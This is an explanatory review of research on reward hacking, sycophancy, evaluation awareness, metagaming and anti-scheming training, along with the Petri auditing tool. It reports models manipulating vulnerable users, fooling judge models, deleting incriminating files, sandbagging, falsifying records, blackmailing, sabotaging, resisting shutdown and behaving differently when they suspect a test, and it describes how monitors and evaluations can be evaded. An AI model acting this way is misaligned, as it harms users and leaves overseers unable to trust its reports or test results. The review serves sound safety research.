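The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write its reasoning privately before replying. It had not done this during training, so the reward had never directly shaped its written reasoning. The reasoning still supported the rewarded behaviour, usually by presenting the harmful advice as good for the user.

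In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model reasoned that the doctors were wrong, and it recommended the drug. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They occasionally found openly manipulative plans in the model's written reasoning, but caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also used an unusually forceful prompt to get detailed explanations.

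Howe and Carroll (2025) tested this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, with reasoning switched on throughout training. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a particular tendency, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring an immediate payoff to a larger, later one. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and produced more strained arguments that it was following them. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

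These arguments sometimes fooled another model that was checking for violations. An untrained copy of the same Llama model correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, but approved them after reading the reasoning. The number of such cases grew during training. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled in at most two of about 60 cases. Developers often use small models for routine checks because they are cheap, and these judges may sometimes do worse when they read a policy's reasoning than when they read only its answer.

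### Does it happen with other models and methods?

The strongest objection to the original study is that Williams and colleagues designed some of its simulated users to be susceptible. They told the rating model that these users wanted approval for a harmful habit, so it is not surprising that giving approval earned reward. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and harmful choices that are always enjoyable. The study shows what behavior training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are.

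In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the therapy, advice and political settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO and measured how much more harmful each became with susceptible users than with others.

The effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings.

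To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only when they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to explicit warnings, but also to be better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs, such as a message that seeks validation.

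Safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited susceptible therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7-billion-parameter chat models did so little or not at all. This suggests the original study may have made the problem look harder to avoid than it is. Its version of KTO chose the best and worst conversations from a large batch, so even a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. With GRPO, a model can usually learn from a harmful reply only if it produces one within a handful of attempts.

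The selection rule could also give susceptible users more influence, because it kept only one eighth of the conversations. If 2% of users were susceptible and all their ratings fell at one extreme or the other, they could supply 16% of the training examples. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so they did not test how much the choice of method matters. Half of their users were susceptible, so they also did not retest the 2% result.

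Their work also suggests that a model can please a susceptible user without manipulation. In the therapy setting, some models earned high ratings with little harmful encouragement, and asking the user questions raised the reward. But refusals, cautious language and referrals to a professional lowered it, so training on this reward would discourage some replies that a vulnerable person may need.

Approval can reward deception even when there is no susceptible minority to target. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions, and the models learned to imitate the winners. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained model produced more of the harmful content being measured, such as false product claims or disinformation. In the other two, both involving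 Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell.

Many of these increases were small in absolute terms. False claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although its pitches won hardly any more often. Disinformation in the same model's social media posts had the largest relative increase, nearly tripling from 1.66% to 4.79%. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from the other model, people preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time. In that case, training on simulated approval also increased approval from real people, while false claims rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%.

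### What real users reward

Real people sometimes reward behaviour that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. People who notice sycophancy disagree about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that 9.46% of online discussions expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy and 9.96% were positive about it.

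*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them in ways they would later regret. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes favoured the riskier reply, so replacing user ratings with a model's judgments doesn't fully remove the problem.

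Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which chatbot replies real users would give a heart, and used its predictions as one of three training rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

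Users often gave a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the model began to say goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes tried to end conversations before the user had finished. As with the false booking, the model had learned what came with approval rather than what deserved it, though here the result was harmless. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an emotionally dependent user may be easiest to please. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation, not kinds of user, so their results don't show whether the model treated susceptible people differently.

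### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

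According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

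OpenAI's usual checks on the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good.

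In both cases, a reward based on immediate approval favoured replies that were bad for some of the people who approved of them. The important difference is that OpenAI did not report any targeting. Its updated model was sycophantic with so many users that the problem was clear within days. Sycophancy towards only 2% of users would have been much harder to notice, but it would still have affected 10 million of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

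Average approval can also conceal severe harm to a few users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases don't show how often such harm occurs or that ChatGPT caused it. The April update can't explain all of the trouble, because OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails about intense conversations in March, according to The Star's republication of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

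### Asking for approval later

When users rate a reply before they know its consequences, one remedy is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025) describes how to avoid a long wait in training by having a model simulate what happens after the conversation, so that the evaluator learns the outcome before giving feedback. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful assistants than immediate feedback did, and users remained satisfied.

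The method suits the false booking case because a customer who learns there is no ticket will no longer approve. It is less certain to help the susceptible therapy user, because the harm from an encouraged addiction may take years to develop and the simulator would have to predict it correctly for that person. Someone who depends heavily on the chatbot might also continue to approve after learning the outcome.

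## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3: models that recognise tests

The models trained on approval learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. A model that can tell simulated users from real ones could treat those two groups differently too. By autumn 2025, some models were saying that they thought they were being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it.

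Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes recognised a test from the behaviour of the simulated user. In one conversation, the simulated user was testing whether the model would flatter people's political views. Three times the user stated a strong opinion, got a balanced reply, and immediately switched to the opposite opinion. Sonnet 4.5 objected that "this isn't how people actually change their minds" and said it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model presents the exchange as a representative example.

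### Why good behaviour becomes ambiguous

A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised might have behaved well anyway, or only because it noticed the test. Policies A and B in the earlier hypothetical example would produce the same result. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. But if the model's score depends on recognising the test, it still overstates how well the model will behave with real users, who rarely remind it of those principles.

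Tests that a model recognises also carry less information. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, the highest true rate of misbehaviour that fits the result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 clean trials, this limit is about 3%. If the model recognised the test in 80 of them, only 20 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to about 14%. Even 14% is optimistic, because the model may have recognised the test in some of the other 20 without mentioning it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the same doubt about trials in which a model says nothing.

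### How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests

Three organisations measured how often Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test. In Anthropic's own audits, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 acted out about 400 kinds of scenario. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion, or refused because of it, in about 13% of the resulting conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested situations in which the model learns it will be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deception in AI models, counted unambiguous mentions in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

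How often Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested depends heavily on the scenario. It did so every time in one set of tests about sabotaging research and 10% of the time in another about financial crime. Anthropic notes that the scenarios the model flagged would usually have looked suspicious to a human reader too, and that it did not flag many subtler ones.

Sonnet 4.5 seems more likely than earlier models to raise the possibility that it is being tested, but no better at detecting tests. When the Institute asked it directly to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models.

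Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tests, while the comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. But in at least some of the tests, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its written reasoning showed it had recognised the test. Apollo could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the good result.

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming, and an automated monitor examined about a tenth of the model's actions. Anthropic found no increase in concerning behaviour over earlier models. This is only partial evidence in Sonnet 4.5's favour, because ordinary programming rarely creates the incentives to misbehave that the tests do.

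### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's researchers then tried to measure how much of the good behaviour depended on recognising tests. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond roughly to concepts. The researchers collected 14 patterns related to testing or artificiality. They obtained four by taking pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. The other ten came from a tool that splits activations into separate features, one of which responds to fake or suspicious content.

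To suppress a pattern *v*, they shifted the activations *h* in the opposite direction at every point in the text:

$$h'=h-\lambda v$$

The strength λ needed some adjustment, because too weak a push had no visible effect and too strong a push made the model incoherent.

The main test used 100 honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete files that would expose its misconduct. The table shows the results for the honeypots and two other sets of tests.

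| Test | Stated awareness | Bad behaviour, normally | Bad behaviour, with suppression | Bad behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 patterns made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Suppressing the most effective ones raised the rate of bad behaviour to 8% or 9%, and suppressing most of the others left it between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount produced no bad behaviour, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

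At face value, the strongest suppression undid about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. On research sabotage it undid only a small part, even though the model recognised that test every time. Recognising tests therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but not all of it.

These estimates could be too low or too high. Suppression didn't always stop the model from mentioning tests, so some recognition probably remained. But a suppressed pattern might have represented ethical behaviour as well as tests, or suppression might have made the model reason less carefully. In the example with the incriminating files, the model deleted them without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual. Without suppression, the model had refused to delete them and hadn't mentioned a test, so unstated recognition may have contributed to its refusal.

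The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, using 50 of the audit scenarios. Suppressing some patterns again made the model behave worse, mostly by following harmful instructions. It didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it never behaved worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

### Did test-like training cause the change?

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argue that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests so often because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the tests. In a training scenario built to tempt a model, the thought "this is a test" tends to lead to the behaviour that earns reward, so training reinforces the thought too.

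Anthropic's evidence supports much of this argument. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios very similar to the 100 honeypots. It mentioned tests more often as training went on, and it also did so during training itself, mostly in scenarios about high-stakes misbehaviour by AI agents. Anthropic also expects the change is related to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviour broadly similar to some of what the tests measured.

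The model's activations changed in a matching way. Between an early version and the final one, the features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that grew most on tests of misbehaviour, while the model's features hardly changed on randomly chosen documents. Suppression also had the largest effect on the honeypots, the test that most resembled the training, though three sets of tests are too few to establish a pattern.

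Another experiment exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If *z*<sub>new</sub> and *z*<sub>old</sub> are the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 give a possible next word, the researchers generated text using

$$z=z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}})$$

Setting α to −1 reproduces Sonnet 4, setting it to 0 reproduces Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference between them. As α increased, the model called the honeypots tests more frequently, and often earlier. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test, but the exaggerated version identified one. Sonnet 4.5 is evidently readier to mention tests than Sonnet 4, among other differences.

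None of this isolates the cause, because Anthropic changed many things between the two models and did not train a copy of Sonnet 4.5 without the test-like scenarios. The argument is also complicated by an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less often than the final model but whose behaviour worsened more easily under suppression. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

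### Opus 4.5: the same remarks without the honeypots

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 two months after Sonnet 4.5. According to its system card, Opus 4.5 never trained on anything resembling a honeypot, but it ended up mentioning tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Opus 4.5 discussed the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of about 1,800 audits.

A model can reach this level without honeypot training, so Pan and Greenblatt's explanation can't be the only one, though it may still be right about Sonnet 4.5. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, as one would expect if removing the honeypots had helped, but the rate rose during the rest of training.

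Anthropic had also replaced the honeypots with conversations in which the convenient solution to a user's problem is unethical. Anthropic thinks that teaching the model to consider why a user might send a prompt may have encouraged it to think of testing as a possible reason. If so, this teaching may have replaced the honeypots as a cause of the model suspecting tests.

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, released between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, gives further evidence that training affects how often a model mentions tests. It mentioned them more than either of the other two. Anthropic said it withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios because Haiku recognised them too often for its behaviour to represent what it would do in reality (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic believes Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less than Haiku because the company had removed parts of the training that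 accidentally encouraged such reasoning.

Hua (2025), in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, suggests a more general cause, that models learn to reason about what earns reward. A model that recognises an alignment test can infer how to act, so recognition would be useful in training whether or not the training scenarios resemble the tests. Hua also notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic removed only the honeypots.

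Suppressing recognition of tests had a weaker effect on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. It did not change Opus 4.5's behaviour in tests about sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it slightly increased blackmail. In the longer audits, bad behaviour rose modestly, but suppressing random features produced some of the same increase. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on recognising tests than Sonnet 4.5's did, although Anthropic used somewhat different patterns and tests for the two models.

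Opus 4.5 fits Pan and Greenblatt's argument best here. A model that learns to behave well in honeypots may come to rely on noticing them, and Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on doing so. But Hua would be more confident in the result if the suppression had stopped Opus 4.5 from mentioning tests altogether, and notes that Anthropic applied the suppression at only one layer of the model.

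Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.5 to predict what the user would write in various conversations. In the misbehaviour tests, it sometimes predicted that the user would write "this is a test", and in rare cases that the user would give instructions for grading the conversation. It sometimes produced similar text for training scenarios about user wellbeing. Opus 4.5 had apparently come to associate some conversations involving troubled users with being graded. The researchers note that such awareness isn't necessarily a problem, and they don't report whether it changed how the model treated those users.

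### Metagaming in o3

OpenAI's o3 shows that evaluation awareness can grow during training that contains no alignment scenarios. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI treat evaluation awareness as a form of metagaming, by which they mean a model's reasoning about how something outside the scenario's story might grade, reward or monitor it. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

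A model working on a programming problem is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will check its answer. It can do this without working out whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it may be wrong about what earns reward. Evaluation awareness in which a model concludes that it is in an alignment test is a special case of metagaming.

The researchers compared versions of o3 from a stretch of training that rewarded only capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of trials in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so the model had not started mentioning alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

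OpenAI found that longer reasoning alone did not explain the increase in metagaming, since in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. The model also had not become much better at telling tests from real use, because it did not significantly improve when the researchers asked it to do so directly. The Institute had found the same for Sonnet 4.5. Both models seem to have changed in what they thought about rather than in what they could detect.

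Incentives affected how often the model referred to being evaluated. In one scenario, the model learns that a score above a threshold will stop its developer from releasing it, which gives it a possible reason to do badly on purpose. References to being evaluated increased substantially over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block the release, although the model was told in both that it was in an evaluation.

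The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that this kind of awareness can grow without alignment scenarios. It is weaker evidence about which part of the capability training was responsible. OpenAI believes that reasoning about grading helps a model earn reward in many tasks, and it has observed similar increases in more recent training runs. Another possibility is that some training tasks rewarded cheating, which would make thinking about the grader especially useful. Comparing training runs with and without such tasks would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

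In Sonnet 4.5, awareness of being tested usually went together with good behaviour, but during o3's capability training it did not. On many of the alignment tests, o3 misbehaved at least as often at the end of that training as at the start, even though it metagamed much more. A model that knows it is being tested can still guess wrongly about what the tester wants.

### Two readings of the same fall

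After the capability stage, o3 had further training, including safety training, before its release. The table compares the model at the end of the capability stage with the released version on three of OpenAI's tests. The first checks whether the model falsely claims to have completed an impossible programming task. In the second, the model is strongly encouraged to pursue a goal and has a reason to falsify records. In the third, it has a reason to do badly on purpose.

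| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Bad behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

In the second row, metagaming and bad behaviour both almost disappeared, so the training may have worked as intended. If so, the model learned to keep honest records for good reasons, so it no longer needed to think about who might be checking.

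The other reading is that the model still considers what the grader will reward but no longer writes this down. It would then behave honestly because it expects honesty to earn reward, and it might be dishonest when it expects nobody to check. OpenAI considers both readings possible and is working on ways to tell them apart.

The other two rows make one version of the second reading less likely. The released model still wrote out its metagaming in more than half of those trials, so it had not learned to leave such reasoning unwritten in general. But it could have learned to do so in situations resembling its safety training. A drop in written metagaming is therefore weak evidence of better motives unless evidence other than the written reasoning confirms the improvement.

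As a check, OpenAI tried suppressing the recognition of tests inside o3 and the earlier version, as Anthropic had done with its own model. Depending on the test, suppression made the models behave better or worse, and in some cases suppressing the recognition and strengthening it each removed the bad behaviour. The researchers take this as a sign that the contrast between tests and real use isn't the one that matters for this model's behaviour. Its reasoning often used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, and referred to whoever might be checking with words such as "watchers".

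Metagaming is much rarer in real use. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. None of these cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The samples come from models other than the one in the table, but the gap is so large that such tests evidently prompt reasoning that ordinary users hardly ever prompt. This makes it harder to predict real behaviour from the tests, whichever reading is correct.

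### Training a model not to scheme

In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI (Schoen and colleagues) deliberately trained models on test-like scenarios and measured both their behaviour and their awareness of being tested. According to Hobbhahn's talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, given soon after Sonnet 4.5's release, the researchers wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Current models don't scheme coherently, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as strategically lying or hiding important information during a short task.

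The researchers started with the released versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They gave each model a short list of principles, beginning with a ban on lying and strategic deception, and had it work through training scenarios in which it could complete its task only by secretly breaking a rule. They kept the attempts in which the model behaved honestly and cited the principles as its reason.

They then trained the model to imitate these attempts without showing it the principles. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only the model's actions, because rewarding its written reasoning might have taught it to write whatever the judge would score highly. To prevent over-refusal, the training also included nearly identical scenarios in which the model could finish the task honestly.

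The tests used 26 scenarios that covered many more kinds of dishonesty than the training did. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in both. These figures include only cases where people read the model's reasoning and confirmed that the deception was intentional. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count might double them.

The models might still have learned only to recognise tests of deception. After training, they mentioned being tested for alignment or honesty in about 5% of trials, about double o3's earlier rate.

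Stated awareness of being tested can't account for most of the improvement. For o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while stated awareness rose by no more than about 3. Even if every newly aware trial would otherwise have involved a covert action, this would explain only about a quarter of the drop. Unstated awareness could account for more, but these figures can't show how much.

The researchers also edited the model's reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When they removed statements that it was in a test and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such statements into reasoning that lacked them, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The second effect is fairly small, though, and most of the covert actions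 continued even with the inserted statements.

The training held up in two further tests. In one, the researchers trained an anti-scheming model further on programming, using over 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the nearly 9% measured before anti-scheming training. In the other, they trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5 in fictional scenarios. Anti-scheming training then made it less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it did, it tended to disclose it. Secret sabotage still occurred, but much less often.

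This study provides the clearest evidence for the general mechanism that Pan and Greenblatt describe, because it compares the same models before and after training on test-like scenarios. That training raised stated awareness of being tested by only a few percentage points, while the capability training that produced o3 had increased it tenfold. Hobbhahn therefore considers ordinary capability training the larger source of the problem. Sonnet 4.5 had received both kinds of training, so either or both could explain its high rate.

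### What developers reported in 2026

Later system cards suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) by examining its activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the findings: the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the main audit conversations. In individual turns, activations alone indicated awareness 6.5% of the time, and the model's words alone did so 0.8% of the time. If this method is reliable, counting only what models say would miss most of what they recognise. This makes the second reading of o3's falling metagaming harder to dismiss, although these are different models.

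Suppressing test recognition again had modest effects. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that it made Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but had limited effects elsewhere. Opus 4.6 may therefore help real users do harm more often than it does in tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also recognised tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, and did not always say so.

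OpenAI treats the problem as a limit on its own results for GPT-6 Astra. Its September 2026 revisions to the system card add that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings. OpenAI also distinguishes metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it is graded, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A test result may still be valid if the model is only metagaming.

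Astra mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer. Apollo, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information.

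OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks drawn from real work probably look less like tests than invented dilemmas do, so this result may be a better guide to everyday behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how the models respond to temptations or difficult users, which are rare in such work.

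A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of its recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

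## Petri: testing with simulated users kept out of training

A developer who trains a model on simulated users also needs a test that those users have not influenced. Petri, the open-source tool that SIM-VAIL runs on, can generate one from written instructions. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI tests, as Mitchell reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

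### How a Petri test works

Each test begins with a seed instruction, which describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. One seed, for example, sets up a programming task with an impossible test that the user tells the model not to change. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the starting instructions for the target (the model under test), plays the user, invents tools such as a file editor, and makes up the results when the target uses them.

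If the target refuses or says it suspects a test, the auditor can also rewind to an earlier message and try something else, which starts a new branch of the conversation. A judge then scores the transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* shows how to choose a different model for each of the three roles.

Rewinding helps the auditor find failures, but it makes them harder to count. The target might mention a test in one branch but not in the next. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results for the last branch, any branch and the average branch. Last-branch results show how well the auditor can avoid raising suspicion, but understate how often the target became suspicious.

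Petri's scores depend on which seeds the developer chose, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target on 181 seeds with two different auditors and had models from three companies judge every transcript. This makes the results less dependent on any one model.

### Why familiar users make a weak test

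Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that training produced policy A or policy B from the earlier hypothetical example, in which only A behaves well with users it does not recognise as simulated. If B recognises a share *d* of the simulated users in a test and misbehaves with the rest, then after *n* conversations without misbehaviour the probability that the model is A is

$$\frac{1}{1+d^{\,n}}$$

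If the test reuses the simulated users from training, B might recognise 98% of them. Twelve clean conversations would then raise the probability of A from 50% to only 56%. If B recognised half the users in a new test, twelve clean conversations would raise the probability of A from 50% to above 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% with the familiar users would take about 340 clean conversations.

A test can lose its independence even if none of its conversations enter training. If a developer scores 150 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably due in part to luck. When the scores have a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), the top scorer among 150 equally good versions will score about 5 points above its true level. The developer needs one test to choose a version and another, unused until the choice is made, to measure it.

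### Making the scenarios realistic

A new auditor and new scenarios help less if the target recognises them as tests too. To reduce this, Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that suggested nobody was watching, and moving the opportunity to misbehave to a later and less obvious point.

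Claude models wrote that they were being tested less often with the new seeds (a median reduction of 21.7%), with the classifier (37.2%), and with both (47.3%). These reductions are relative, so a model that used to mention a test in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 11% with both.

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the simulated environment, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, and better simulation can remove them. Others come from the task itself, such as giving a model unusual authority and access to secrets, and removing these would often remove the temptation being tested. Anthropic's changes to make the tests more realistic also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some of these models had missed the opportunity, so less bad behaviour in a more realistic test doesn't always mean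 that the model resisted temptation.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic's researchers guided these changes by whether models said they were being tested. They expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Ivanov, who builds alignment tests from real sessions, reports that Petri's changes work well against stated recognition, but that models still identify the transcripts as tests when asked afterwards. Ivanov gives no figures, but the criticism is plausible because the researchers had improved what they measured, much as a policy in training does.

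### The realism win rate

Asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test is also flawed, because some models mistake real conversations for tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead show a judge two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

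In programming scenarios with an impossible test, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 4.6%, meaning that the judge failed to identify 4.6% of its transcripts as tests. Giving the auditor real system instructions, tool definitions and code to copy raised the rate to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target, cheated about as often in these more realistic versions as in the ordinary ones. This is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but the judge still identified about two thirds of the new ones. A model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

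Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding real materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

The choice of real transcripts also matters, especially for edge-case users. When Kissane and colleagues paired real conversations with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick those containing harmful requests as the tests. It was least likely to pick coding sessions, and conversations with vulnerable users fell in between. A low win rate for a simulated person in crisis may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to label unusual users as tests rather than a fault in the simulation. The researchers also failed to make chat tests more realistic, a significant limit because most vulnerable users use models through chat.

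### Near chance on ordinary work

Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute separated the effect of the environment from that of the task. They took coding tasks that the Institute's staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had an auditor simulate them in a close imitation of that software. Most models did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

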